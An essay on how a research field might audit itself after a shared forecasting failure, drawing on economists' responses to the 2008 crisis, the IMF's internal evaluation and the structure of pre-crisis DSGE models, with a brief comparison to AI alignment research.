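# How a research field should audit itself after a collective forecasting failure

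## What economists missed in 2008 and how they first explained it

A field audit is an organised inquiry into what a research field expected, how far it was wrong, why, and what should change. It follows a collective forecasting failure, which is a large error about the future that most of the field's leading members shared. Economics had such a failure in 2008, when a financial crisis grew into a world recession that almost no forecaster had predicted. Economists then argued for years about why it had surprised them. Researchers who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) now have mistaken expectations of their own to review, but economists started earlier and left a long written record.

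### From the housing boom to the world recession

The trouble began in American housing. Between 1998 and 2006, average US home prices more than doubled and household mortgage debt rose from 61 to 97 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), according to Weinberg's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*, a history on the website of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Part of the growth came from subprime mortgages, loans to people with a poor credit record or too little money for a large deposit. Lenders repackaged these loans as securities and sold them to investors. Subprime loans rose from 8 percent of new mortgages in 2003 to about 22 percent in 2005, according to a timeline by Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school journal.

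Housing activity peaked in 2006. During 2007 more than 25 subprime lenders said they were in serious trouble, and the largest, New Century Financial, filed for bankruptcy in April. Investors could see that mortgage securities would lose money but didn't know who would bear the losses, and in August 2007 some began to avoid short-term debt backed by subprime loans. The following spring JPMorgan Chase took over the investment bank Bear Stearns with the Federal Reserve's help. In September 2008 another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, filed for bankruptcy, and a day later the Federal Reserve propped up the insurer AIG.

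The US recession ran from December 2007 to June 2009. Rich records in *The Great Recession* that output fell 4.3 percent from peak to trough and unemployment reached 10 percent. He puts the fall in home prices at about 30 percent, while Weinberg, using different start and end dates, puts it at a little over a fifth. Anyone scoring an old forecast of house prices has to choose those dates first.

The rest of the world followed, and forecasters were slow to see how far. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook (WEO) Update* (2009), published in January, forecast that world output would grow by half a percent that year, about 1¾ points less than the IMF had forecast in November. In April, the IMF's *Global Economy Contracts, With Slow Recovery Next Year* (2009) forecast that output would shrink by 1.3 percent. The forecast fell by roughly three and a half points in five months, all after Lehman had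 failed.

Private forecasters had done no better beforehand. In *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*, a column that appears on the finance blog Naked Capitalism, IMF economists Ahir and Loungani found that the consensus forecast late in the preceding year had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008–09. But this is close to the normal rate. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) studied 63 countries and found, as BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported, that the private-sector consensus had predicted five of the 153 recessions between 1992 and 2014 by April of the year before. Economists nearly always miss recessions that far ahead, so if 2008 was a special failure, it must be for some reason other than missing the date.

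The economist Paul Krugman drew that conclusion in September 2009. In Frankel's summary, Krugman thought economists had two worse questions to answer: why most macroeconomists had not seen a severe recession as even a potential danger, and why they could not imagine a breakdown of the most liquid markets in New York and London.

### The Queen's question and the Academy's reply

On 5 November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II opened a new building at the London School of Economics, where Luis Garicano, director of research in the management department, explained the crisis to her. By his account, she asked, "If these things were so large, how come everyone missed them?" (quoted in *Queen Baffled by Credit Crisis* on the blog Calculated Risk, 2008). According to Hello! (2008), he replied that people at each step had relied on someone else and believed they were acting properly.

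The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, took up the question. It gathered 33 people for a forum on 17 June 2009, and on 22 July the two convenors, the economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy, wrote to the Queen. They began their letter, published as *The Global Financial Crisis* (Besley and Hennessy, 2009), by conceding that many people had foreseen the crisis, though nobody had foreseen its exact form, its timing or its ferocity. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had both issued warnings.

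Besley and Hennessy called the oversight "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people", who had examined individual risks but not how they added up. Risk managers (one large bank reputedly had 4,000 of them) calculated the danger in one instrument or one part of the business at a time. Central bankers watched inflation, which stayed low and showed no sign of trouble. Most policymakers thought it better to clean up after a bubble than to stop one, because that had more or less worked after the dot-com crash. Each person's work looked sound by the usual measures, but no authority was responsible for the combined risk.

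The phrase was widely repeated, but it is a weak diagnosis because some people plainly had imagined the danger. The Academy's own second letter, discussed below, mentions a 2006 paper from the British government's Horizon-Scanning Centre on the risks of securitisation and derivatives. In that case, the failure came after the danger had been identified. The first letter was also gentle with economists. It blamed bankers, politicians and regulators, but gave economic models only half a sentence. The guest list may partly explain this. It included the Treasury's top civil servant, a deputy governor of the Bank of England and a director of the Financial Services Authority, then the bank regulator, and Besley himself sat on the Bank's interest-rate committee. Brittan (2009), in *Economists Shuffle the Deckchairs*, pointed out that the Academy had listed him as an attendee and dissociated himself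 from the letter's views.

### Three rival answers

Within a week the economist Tom Palley sent the Queen his own letter. In *A Better Letter to the Queen*, Palley (2009) blamed "the sociology of the economics profession". He argued that economists had grown arrogant and closed-minded, and that anyone who did not accept the dominant view faced exclusion. He also argued that the crisis was predictable and that some had predicted it, and he listed three articles from 2006, including one titled "The Weak Recovery and the Coming Deep Recession".

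Three articles are weak support, and a list of warnings that came true encourages hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was. To judge whether the dissenters had real foresight, a reader in 2009 would have needed every warning they issued, including those of recessions that never happened, and Palley did not provide that count.

Palley's charge also differs from groupthink, with which it is often confused. In groupthink, members of a cohesive group reason from shared premises without questioning them. Members may have doubts but keep quiet to preserve the group's agreement, often without any threat to their careers. Palley argued that economists who dissented faced exclusion. An auditor could search the record for dissenters who lost posts or could not get their papers published, which would support Palley's charge. Unspoken doubts among insiders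 who had little to fear from voicing them would point to groupthink instead.

On 10 August ten economists, organised by Geoffrey Hodgson of the University of Hertfordshire, sent another reply, *Letter to the Queen* (Hodgson, 2009). They agreed with much of what Besley and Hennessy had written but objected that the pair had not criticised how economists are trained. They argued that graduate programmes had come to reward mathematical technique for its own sake and had dropped psychology, philosophy and economic history, so graduates lacked the judgement to weigh a warning that came without numbers. They cited a commission of the American Economic Association, set up in 1988, which had feared that universities were producing too many "idiot savants". In October Hodgson (2009), in *The Financial Crisis*, claimed that two Nobel laureates and more than 2,000 signatories supported the charge that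 economists had mistaken mathematical beauty for truth.

The complaint predates the crash, so the critics did not invent it to fit, which counts in their favor. But economists had also trained this way through two decades of mostly good years, and the letter does not link the training to the missed warnings by comparing narrowly and broadly trained economists. *The dismal (and dangerous) science* (2009), a post on the blog Memex, relays a simpler objection from Richard Posner, the American judge and legal scholar. He pointed out that the Queen had asked about the failure to foresee one financial collapse, not about the health of modern economics.

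The longest critique came out of a week's discussion at a 2008 workshop. In *The Financial Crisis and the Systemic Failure of Academic Economics*, Colander, Föllmer and colleagues (2009) argued that standard models were built in a way that excluded crises. Many such models use a "representative agent", a single imaginary person who stands for everyone in the economy. With only one person in the model, no bank can fail to repay another and no panic can spread, so the model cannot represent systemic risk.

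They also criticised the risk-management tools that banks used. Each user treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed. If most of the market runs the same tool, a small fall in prices prompts them all to sell at once, and the selling causes a large fall, which the tool's assumptions had ruled out. This happened in October 1987, when automated hedging helped drive US share prices down by about 20 percent in a day. For the newer mortgage-based securities, modellers often had no historical data and ran simulations on fairly arbitrary assumptions about how defaults would move together.

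Colander and colleagues also charged the modellers with an ethical failure. They thought it almost inconceivable that such bright people did not know how fragile their models were, and concluded that the modellers had probably not considered it their job to warn the public. They wanted an ethical code for economists. Their argument about representative agents holds logically, at least for the models it describes, but the ethical charge rests on a guess about what modellers knew, unsupported by interviews or documents. They also predicted that most popular macroeconomic models would fail a fair comparison with plain statistical ones, but they did not run that comparison in the paper, and they had themselves written about several of the alternative methods they recommended. They may still be right, but somebody else should do the testing, starting with the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium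 (DSGE) models that were standard in macroeconomics.

Each of the four answers would send an auditor to a different archive and a reformer to a different budget.

| Answer | Diagnosis | Remedy it implies | Evidence that would bear it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besley and Hennessy | Nobody added the separate risks together | A shared early-warning capacity across government | Internal papers in which each body saw its own slice of the risk and none combined them |
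| Palley | The profession shut out dissent | More open hiring, journals and official posts | Careers of dissenters and of equally able conformists, with the full forecasting record of both |
| Hodgson | Training favoured technique over substance | History, psychology and philosophy in the curriculum; a wider range of models | More warnings from broadly trained economists than from narrowly trained ones |
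| Colander and colleagues | Models excluded crises, and modellers kept quiet about it | Models of financial networks, stricter tests against data, an ethical code | Alternative models that raise an alarm when fed only the data of 2006; records of what modellers told users |

An and colleagues later found that private and official forecasts of recessions were virtually identical. Bank economists and civil servants have different employers, so an explanation based on the culture of one kind of institution looks doubtful. Shared training, shared models or copying would fit the finding better, but it doesn't distinguish among them.

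### What turns a debate into an audit

The exchange of 2009 was a debate, and often a good one. A field audit needs four things that it lacked.

An audit states its standard for performance before anyone passes judgement. An economist who failed to predict an event may still have identified the risks behind it, so the verdict can depend on which of the two is the standard. Besley and Hennessy used both within two sentences. An audit also defines which people, documents and dates it covers. The letter-writers picked their own examples, and Hodgson's group offered to document the complaints of famous economists on request.

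An audit also names its auditors, who should not be assessing their own work. The Academy's forum was meant to prepare for what Besley and Hennessy called an "unofficial command paper", after the documents that British governments present to Parliament. The Academy named the forum's two convenors, but one of them was a serving member of a body whose policy was under discussion.

Last, someone must have a duty to follow up. On 15 December 2009 the Academy held the second forum it had promised, on how government might scan the horizon for financial shocks. *Financial and Economic Horizon-scanning* (Besley and Hennessy, 2010) reports that participants agreed things should improve but were reluctant to endorse a regular summary of risks, and that nobody volunteered themselves or their institution to lead the work. The convenors closed by suggesting that the Queen ask the Cabinet Office for a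 monthly summary, since officials could hardly refuse her. When she visited the Bank of England in December 2012, an economist there, Sujit Kapadia, gave her three more reasons why economists had missed the crisis. According to Fox News, he said that crises, like earthquakes, are rare and hard to predict, that calm markets had made people complacent, and that few had understood how interconnected the financial system was. By then the IMF had published an evaluation of its own performance before the crisis, which came much closer to an audit.

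### A younger field with the same problem

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers study, for example, how to tell whether a model is hiding something from its developers, and how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. The field is young and small. By rough estimates, technical AI safety, the wider area that includes it, had about 300 full-time workers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Training fellowships in AI safety expect another 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 alone, so many newcomers will have no memory of what the field expected five years ago. Economists had centuries of past crises to study, but alignment researchers prepare largely for systems that nobody has built yet, so their choice of project is partly a bet on what those systems will be like. A researcher who expects AI to go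 from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few weeks will look for methods that work the first time, while one who expects that to take ten years can try methods on today's models and repair what breaks. A researcher with a wrong expectation can therefore work on the wrong problem for years, and may not find out for a long time because many of the events they are predicting have not happened. Some alignment researchers have begun to review their own mistaken expectations, but they have no agreed procedure for doing it.

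## Setting the yardstick, the evidence and the auditors

The nearest thing to a field audit after 2008 came from inside the IMF. Since July 2001 the IMF has had an Independent Evaluation Office, which is independent of its managers and at arm's length from its Executive Board, whose directors represent member governments. A team led by Ruben Lamdany and Nancy Wagner investigated why the IMF had given so little warning of the crisis. The Board discussed the team's report on 26 January 2011, and the office released it two weeks later. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) covers one employer of economists, not the whole profession. But IMF economists shared many of their models and assumptions with colleagues elsewhere, and the evaluators could read papers that no outside critic had seen.

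They were judging what the IMF calls surveillance. IMF economists monitor the world economy and each member's economy, and have a duty to warn governments of danger. Twice a year they publish the *World Economic Outlook*, mainly about growth and inflation, and the *Global Financial Stability Report*, about banks and markets. They also visit member countries and write a report on each for the Board.

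### Warnings instead of predictions

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office conceded that the IMF had not anticipated the crisis, its timing or its size, but chose not to use that as its yardstick. Instead, it asked whether staff had identified the weaknesses making the financial system fragile, and what they had told member countries about them. It also asked whether staff had studied how trouble in finance could damage the wider economy, and what had stopped them from delivering unwelcome messages.

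This standard looks lenient, but the economist Robert Lucas (2009) had already argued in *In defence of the dismal science* that anything stricter would be unfair. He wrote that economists will never have models that forecast sudden falls in asset prices. He relied on the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that an asset's price reflects all relevant information that is generally available. If an economist had a formula that reliably forecast a crash one week ahead, investors would learn of it and sell at once, so prices would fall a week early. For the same reason, Lucas saw no point in searching for officials who could spot bubbles and burst them, and wrote that the public could not afford to hire such people if they existed.

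Lucas also defended some simulations that Frederic Mishkin, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, had presented in the summer of 2007 and that critics thought falsely reassuring. Lucas replied that Mishkin was forecasting what would happen if no crisis occurred. Such a forecast is legitimate, but anyone who must act on it also needs to know how likely a crisis is, and Lucas mentioned no such estimate. He did write that Mishkin and Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, had recognised the potential for a crisis in 2007. An auditor can therefore fairly ask whether IMF economists had recognised it too, and whom they told.

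Several of Lucas's critics accepted his point about dates. The economist John Kay, in *The Map Is Not the Territory*, agreed that nobody could have had objective grounds for predicting Lehman's bankruptcy on 15 September, because people would have acted on the prediction and probably brought the bank down immediately. But he thought this was only part of the truth, since some investors did foresee the crisis. The journalist Justin Fox, in a passage quoted by the blog Noahpinion (2012), saw no logical reason why people couldn't judge when markets are at greater risk than normal.

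In *Lucas roundtable*, Markus Brunnermeier explained how a bubble could last even when many investors suspected it. An investor who thinks prices are too high does not know when others will start to sell, and betting against the bubble too early can be ruinous. Many therefore stay invested, and prices remain too high for a long time before they fall abruptly. The price is wrong even though nobody can easily profit from knowing it. He concluded that central banks and regulators should watch for bubbles as they form.

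Lucas's argument therefore excuses economists who missed the date of the crash, but it is a much weaker defence of those who missed the fragility behind it. Economists in 2006 did not need to forecast any prices to see that mortgage lenders had lowered their standards. The argument still casts doubt on part of the evaluators' yardstick. When they criticised the IMF for playing down a housing bubble, they assumed that somebody could have recognised one in time, which Lucas doubted.

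The opposite complaint is that the yardstick is too lenient on forecasters. The economist Dean Baker (2011) called the evaluation remarkable, but in a version of his column published by Common Dreams as *Some Market Discipline for Economists* (2011), he argued that so much attention to finance made the story needlessly complicated, because bubbles are simple. By that reasoning, economists should face a simpler test of whether they noticed that house prices could not last. The evaluators' own evidence supports him. They noted that by mid-2006 American newspapers and magazines were full of worries about the housing bubble, and that the FBI had warned in 2004 of an "epidemic" of mortgage fraud.

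Still, the IMF failed even the easier test. The evaluators also learned more from it than they would have from a test of prediction. Nearly everyone failed to predict the crash, so a test of prediction would have done little to separate good work from bad. By asking about vulnerabilities, the evaluators found that in May 2007 the IMF's Swiss team was worried about high leverage, meaning heavy borrowing, at Switzerland's two largest banks, while the American team was still calling the big banks sound.

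The yardstick's main flaw is that the evaluators never defined how specific or prominent a warning had to be. For years, the IMF staff's main worry was that global imbalances (large US trade deficits and matching surpluses elsewhere) would end in a collapse of the dollar and a jump in interest rates. During the crisis, investors instead rushed to buy dollars, and interest rates fell to new lows. The evaluators still credited the IMF with rightly stressing the imbalances, and faulted it only for not connecting them to the risks in finance. A stricter auditor would have counted the warning as a failed forecast.

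The office also changed how it described its purpose. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IEO Progress Report* (October 2009) gave the aim as helping the IMF to prevent systemic crises, or at least to warn its members of impending ones. By 2011 the evaluators considered crises inherently unpredictable and wanted warnings about risks instead. The change is defensible, but the evaluators made it after their work had begun.

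### How the evaluators gathered their evidence

The evaluators concentrated on 2004 to 2007. They could read what staff had written at the time, so they did not have to rely on people's later recollections. But a four-year period that ends in a crisis cannot show how often IMF staff had raised false alarms. The choice of countries made this problem worse. The evaluators covered 39 countries and the European Union, selecting the G20, some financial centres, and countries that had arranged IMF support after the crisis. A small country that had ignored a warning and come through unharmed had little chance of being included.

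The auditors' great advantage was access to internal comments on drafts, as well as papers for confidential Board sessions, including documents that the IMF would keep closed for years. This let them test the common suspicion that official forecasters know more than they dare to publish. The suspicion proved mostly wrong. IMF staff gave the Board much the same reassuring account in private as they gave the public, and they raised their growth forecast as late as July 2007.

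The evaluators also held interviews, focus groups and workshops with government officials, Board members, current and former IMF staff, private financial firms and other international bodies. Interviewees can explain why something is missing from the documents, such as a criticism that someone decided not to write down. But they already knew the outcome, and hindsight bias can make people remember faint doubts as firm ones. The evaluators quoted staff without naming them, which probably made the staff more candid but makes their statements harder to check.

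The team used two existing surveys to gauge staff opinion. One came from the office's separate study of IMF research. The other came from a single regional department, among those whose countries the crisis had hit hardest, which had surveyed its own staff in October 2009. Using existing surveys saved time, but it limited the evaluators to questions that others had written for different purposes.

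They combined this evidence by triangulation, approaching each question through several independent sources and treating agreement as confirmation. When one person's view differed from the rest, they examined it further and discarded it unless they found additional support. This protects an audit from one person with a grudge, but it is an awkward way to study groupthink. People who share the same premises will agree whether or not they are right, and in 2005 the lone dissenter was sometimes the person worth hearing.

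The office also submitted its preliminary findings to ten outside advisers, who met in Paris in October 2010. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Summary of Views of the Advisory Group* (2010), they judged the evaluation forthright and balanced. The evaluators had written that IMF staff were perhaps intellectually captured by the authorities of rich countries, but the advisers called it "a case of complete intellectual capture".

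They had experience and authority, but they also had a stake in the outcome. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Annual Report 2011* (2011) describes them as eminent former government officials. One was Rachel Lomax, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, whom the office had also invited to a workshop on the evaluation in July 2009. Another, William White, had criticized pre-crisis policy, and officials often named him as one of the few who had voiced grave concerns, so a finding that the IMF had ignored its critics vindicated him.

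Finally, the evaluators said their aim was learning rather than accountability. People talk more freely when nobody is looking for a culprit, and the evaluators also took this aim as permission to use hindsight when drawing lessons. But it left their account of decisions vague, because they could describe a warning that had no effect without establishing who had received it and what that person had done. Baker pointed to their finding that staff who conformed were not penalized for being wrong, and an audit that names nobody does not change that.

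### What the IMF had told its members

Until the financial market turmoil of summer 2007, the IMF's main message was optimistic. In the April 2007 *World Economic Outlook*, its staff predicted continued strong growth and judged that global risks had declined since September 2006. In August 2007, IMF managers still considered the outlook "very favorable".

The *Global Financial Stability Report* contained better warnings. In 2005 it described a shortage of liquidity, meaning ready cash and willing buyers, as having been a major blind spot, and called complacency the most important risk in good times. But it did not estimate how large the losses might be, and it surrounded the warnings with assurances that the system was sound. Officials in member countries told the IMF Independent Evaluation Office that IMF staff gave them a "laundry list of warnings" with no order of priority, and many admitted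 that they had time to read only the executive summaries. Almost half of the survey respondents in the IMF's regional departments seldom or never used the *Global Financial Stability Report*.

The IMF did not follow up other internal warnings either. Its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, gave one in 2005. In 2006 a team of IMF financial experts sketched how a systemic crisis might unfold. They pointed out that banks in several countries had invested in US mortgage securities, and that nobody knew where the risk had ended up.

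The IMF's record was weakest in the countries where the crisis began. Its staff praised light regulation in the United States and Britain and urged other rich countries to copy it. They told Germany that its banks were not profitable enough by international standards, although a senior official later admitted to the evaluators that high bank profits in the United States and Britain had been a warning sign. Staff first analysed subprime lending in their July 2007 report on the United States, more than six months after the trouble had surfaced. The IMF had asked repeatedly between 2004 and 2007 to examine the American financial system in depth, but the US authorities had refused. Had they agreed, the examiners might still have judged the system strong. In a similar examination of Britain, updated in February 2006, IMF examiners noted the growth of subprime lending there but called the country's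 banking system one of the strongest among advanced economies.

Iceland is the starkest case. Its banking sector had grown from about 100 percent of GDP in 2003 to almost 1,000 percent. IMF staff mentioned the sector's size in 2007 but did not treat it as urgent. They worried that the economy was overheating, but judged that the banks looked able to withstand significant shocks. One Board member objected that Iceland was essentially operating as a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. After that round of talks, the IMF left its Iceland team without a chief for about six months. In August 2008, shortly before the banks failed, staff issued two papers, one fairly reassuring about the banks and the other alarming about the economy.

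The evaluators had some evidence on whether the IMF could have done better with what it knew. It came from the Vulnerability Exercise, which IMF departments had used since 2001 to look for signs of crisis in emerging markets. With data from September 2007, the exercise gave a medium or high rating to every emerging market that later asked for an IMF programme. That is a good result, though the evaluators did not discuss how many other countries received the same ratings and avoided a crisis. The IMF had left rich countries out of the exercise, even though some senior staff and Board members suggested in 2003–04 that it include them. The evaluators could not fully establish why, but some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell the governments concerned.

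In 2009 the IMF extended the exercise to rich countries, and its staff reran the new version on data available in 2006. The new version would have rated the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland at high risk of a financial crisis in 2007. The evaluators cautioned that its designers had the benefit of hindsight. People who already know which countries collapsed can choose indicators that pick those countries out, sometimes without realising it. The rerun shows that the relevant data existed in 2006. To show that anyone would have thought of combining them that way, staff would have had to settle on the method first and then try it on crises and calm years that they had not used to design it.

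### Four groups of causes

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office sorted the causes into analytical weaknesses, organisational impediments, internal governance problems and political constraints. The evaluators admitted that many causes fit more than one group and that their view of which mattered most was subjective.

The evaluators put analytical weaknesses at the centre of the worst failures. IMF staff were a cohesive group of macroeconomists who believed that market discipline would keep large financial firms safe and that crises were unlikely in advanced countries. The evaluators called this groupthink. Staff also deferred to central banks that had better data and many well-qualified economists. They were watching for a dollar crisis and overlooked other dangers, which may have been confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what fits one's expectations. They favoured DSGE models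 in which money and asset markets barely appeared, and they made too little use of balance sheets, which show who owes what to whom.

The evaluators denied that missing data was a core reason for the forecasting failure. They said IMF staff had ignored or misread figures they already had, such as those on credit growth and household debt. Poor data had not stopped staff from praising securitisation or from warning about risks in emerging markets where figures were scarce. In April 2008, staff estimated that financial sector losses could reach $1 trillion, although they had gained no new access to information. The comparison with emerging markets is persuasive because the IMF gave stronger warnings there with worse data. The 2008 estimate is weaker evidence because months of turmoil had already shown staff where to look.

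The organisational trouble was mostly a lack of contact between departments, which staff called silos. Departments usually saw each other's drafts only after the writers had settled their views, and financial specialists complained of a culture clash with the macroeconomists.

The evaluators classed incentives under governance. Several senior staff members told them that expressing strong contrary views could "ruin one's career". Frequent changes in leadership did not help either, as the IMF had three managing directors and an acting one during these years.

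The evidence for political pressure was weaker. Staff and managers reported no overt pressure from the American authorities over the IMF's messages about the United States, although officials in some other large countries had pushed for softer wording. Self-censorship was more common. Staff doubted that they could speak frankly to the IMF's largest shareholders, and one said "you're owned by these governments".

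These quotations fit Palley's charge that dissenters faced exclusion better than they fit groupthink. Baker conflated the two when he described groupthink as saying what bosses and peers want to hear. The IMF needs people who start from a different premise if its staff share a mistaken one, but it needs to protect its existing staff if they are afraid to dissent. The evaluators found signs of both problems and did not try to measure how much of the silence each explained.

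The regional department's survey, which the IMF Independent Evaluation Office summarised in an annex, suggests that many staff felt unheard. Just under half of the economists agreed that others listened to their ideas and considered them. Fewer than a third thought their department could make itself heard when departments reviewed one another's papers. About 85 percent thought incentives hindered work across countries, and only a fifth thought country teams learned enough from each other. Yet just under half rated the department strong or very strong at assessing vulnerabilities.

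In the same survey, 98 percent of respondents thought it important to give priority to vulnerabilities and crisis risks. They answered in October 2009, a year after Lehman failed, so the figure probably reflects what they learned from the crisis more than what they believed in 2006. The evaluators did not report a response rate. They also gave no results from a department unaffected by the crisis, so nobody can tell whether staff were more discouraged where the warnings failed than where they succeeded.

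### Remedies and replies

The evaluators made five broad recommendations: encourage candour and dissent, reward staff who "speak truth to power", build finance into economic assessments, get departments to work together, and give members one clear message about risks. Their detailed suggestions are easier to check. They wanted a risk unit reporting directly to management to study unlikely disasters, regular sessions with outside analysts who disagreed with the IMF, and experienced financial specialists on visits to the largest economies. They also proposed letting staff publish country reports without the Board's endorsement, and having an outside consultant regularly ask staff whether they felt able to challenge official views. They wanted the IMF to err more often on the side of warning when the whole system was at stake.

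Hiring different people may achieve little on its own. *Groupthink at the IMF?*, a post on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva, argued that an organisation can train and promote its recruits into the same habits, so it also has to change incentives and give newcomers real authority to push their ideas.

On the day the evaluation was released, the IMF (2011) announced that its managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, welcomed it and broadly endorsed the recommendations. He called the failure to warn "a humbling fact". He also said that the recommendations were very general and that the IMF would have to make them practical within its budget. The IMF had already begun several reforms, including extending the Vulnerability Exercise to rich countries.

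IMF staff accepted the main verdict and the general direction of the recommendations but disputed much of the reasoning (IMF, 2011). They called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation", and wanted to know how colleagues had weighed contrary views against the larger body of mainstream evidence. Their objection was fair, because saying that a group failed to question its premises is close to restating that it missed the danger, unless the auditor can show how a particular doubt arose and why people dismissed it. The evaluators had asked why Rajan's warning was not followed up and heard several explanations, including a turf battle and a belief that the risk was remote, but they could not determine which was right.

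Staff also doubted that the evidence supported more diverse hiring. Most financial experts of every background had missed the crisis too, and those the evaluators praised for foresight were mainly macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities. VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama* similarly describes the IMF as part of a "global groupthink" that it both absorbed and reinforced. It is hard to separate an institution's faults from those of the whole profession by auditing that institution alone.

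Staff argued that without figures on banks' hidden exposures, nobody could tell whether securitisation was spreading risk or concentrating it. According to the IMF's *The Chairman's Summing Up* (2011), many Board directors shared the concern about data. Staff needed the hidden figures to work out which banks would suffer, but they could have seen from public figures that households were borrowing heavily against houses whose prices might fall. The evaluators were therefore right that staff could have warned earlier, though probably not with much precision.

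Staff also accused the evaluators of quoting selectively. They claimed that the full passages on the United States and Britain mentioned many of the vulnerabilities but misjudged their importance. An auditor can prevent this dispute by publishing each passage in full beside the verdict on it.

Their most serious objection was to the advice to err towards warning. They argued that economists who list every conceivable danger will miss fewer crises but raise more false alarms, and that governments will then stop listening. Several directors agreed. The evaluators had no good answer because they had not counted the IMF's false alarms, so they could not say how many more would be worth accepting for a better chance of catching the next crisis.

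### Who should hold the audit

The IMF has used three kinds of auditor: a permanent evaluation office, an outsider invited for the occasion, and the people whose work is being examined.

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent evaluation office | Strong towards managers, weaker towards whoever approves its budget | Best, including confidential papers, while staff cooperate | Deep knowledge of the institution, with specialists hired as needed |
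| Invited outsider | Depends on who chooses the person and who may edit the result | Whatever the host agrees to open | Often high, but the best qualified have usually worked in the field |
| The field's own members | Weakest, since they judge themselves and their colleagues | They know the unwritten history, but mostly their own part of it | Highest on technical matters, poorest at noticing premises they share |

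A permanent evaluation office can change how people behave before it evaluates their work. In the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Views on the IEO from Current and Former Management and Senior Staff*, an IMF insider recalled that staff working on Greece were reading the office's earlier evaluation of Argentina because they expected their own work to be evaluated one day. An auditor appointed after a failure cannot have that effect on the people who caused it.

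But the office depends on the institution it examines. The Board approves its budget, even though the evaluators had to judge the Board's own part in surveillance. That budget was $5.5 million for the 2012 financial year, and the office finishes fewer than two evaluations a year on average. Staff can also obstruct its work. When the office examined the IMF's role in the euro crisis, its team faced an "unacceptable degree of noncooperation" from management and staff, according to a Peterson Institute paper by someone who had sat on a panel that reviewed a draft of the evaluation.

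Some outside reviewers are closer to the institution than others. For its *2011 Triennial Surveillance Review*, the IMF published a report by Boorman and Ter-Minassian (2011) on what member governments thought of its work. Both had directed IMF departments, and Boorman had also commented on the evaluation office's work on the crisis. They knew whom to ask and what the answers meant, but they were assessing an institution they had helped to run. The IMF also obtained a commentary from Martin Wolf, a newspaper columnist who was further removed from the institution. In 2012, the Bank of England invited outsiders to review its work.

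Self-examination is quick and well informed. IMF staff had reviewed the failure in several papers by 2009, and they later maintained that their conclusions were similar to the evaluators'. In 2008 and 2010, the Swiss bank UBS published examinations of its own losses, according to Institutional Investor. Insiders can spot technical errors that an outsider would miss. But the economists who in 2006 thought a crisis in a rich country unlikely would have been poor judges of whether that belief was reasonable.

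A research field has no executive board to fund a permanent audit office and no single archive to open, so its audit team will probably have to include both outsiders and members of the field. Somebody must also have the standing to request the audit. Advisers to the IMF's evaluation office wanted a separate external review of why the standard framework of macroeconomics had largely ignored banks and lending. That review was outside the scope of the IMF evaluation, and nobody at the IMF could have ordered the economics profession to undergo it.

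## Testing whether the models were at fault

Economists have since done much of the review that the IMF's advisers wanted, but it is scattered across separate papers, and many of these economists had built the models or opposed them for years. An auditor can use their evidence to ask whether the economists of 2007 had bad luck, had left something important out of their models, or had chosen a kind of model that could not do the job.

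### A pre-crisis model in three equations

A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model is a set of equations for a whole economy. "Dynamic" means that what people do today depends on what they expect tomorrow, "stochastic" means that random shocks disturb the economy, and "general equilibrium" means that the markets for goods, labour and capital must all balance at once. Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published the best-known pre-crisis example in 2007. Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide (2014), in *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models*, write it out in more than a dozen equations. The simplified versions of the three central equations below leave out investment, habits and other refinements. Each variable is the gap between its current value and its long-run path, and $E_t$ marks an expectation people form in quarter $t$.

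The demand equation sets how much people spend:

$$y_t = E_t[y_{t+1}] - \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(R_t - E_t[\pi_{t+1}] + b_t\right)$$

Here $y$ is output, $R$ is the central bank's interest rate and $\pi$ is inflation. The interest rate minus expected inflation is the real cost of borrowing. When it rises, households put off spending, and $\sigma$ measures how reluctant they are to do so. If $\sigma$ is 2, a rise of one percentage point cuts spending by half a percent relative to what households expect to spend next quarter. The last term, $b_t$, is a shock that makes people want to save more for reasons outside the model.

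The inflation equation describes how firms set prices:

$$\pi_t = \beta E_t[\pi_{t+1}] + \kappa\, mc_t + \lambda_t$$

Marginal cost, $mc$, is what it costs a firm to produce one more unit. Because firms can reset their prices only now and then, inflation depends on the costs they expect in future as well as today's. The weight on the future, $\beta$, is slightly below 1. If firms rarely reset their prices, $\kappa$ is small and inflation barely reacts to a slump. Shocks to profit margins enter through $\lambda$.

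The interest-rate rule describes the central bank:

$$R_t = \psi_1 \pi_t + \psi_2\,(y_t - y^f_t) + r_t$$

The bank raises its rate when inflation is high or when output exceeds $y^f$, the level the economy would reach if prices and wages adjusted freely. Any surprise in policy enters through $r$.

Suppose households suddenly want to save more, so $b_t$ rises. They spend less, firms produce less, costs fall and inflation slows. The central bank cuts its rate, which makes saving less attractive, and output recovers as the shock fades. Recessions in the model all run roughly like this, with a shock from outside the economy followed by a recovery.

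These equations include no banks or houses, and nobody in them can go bankrupt. A single representative household does all the spending, so the debts that families owe each other disappear. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt (2018) explain in *On DSGE Models* that the assumptions ensure this household never reaches a borrowing limit. The closest equivalent to a credit crunch is a rise in $b_t$, which the modeller has to put in from outside because no build-up of mortgage debt inside the model can cause one. Modellers also solved the equations by linear approximation, partly because computers could not handle the full versions. In a linear model, a shock twice as large has exactly twice the effect, so there is no threshold beyond which lenders panic.

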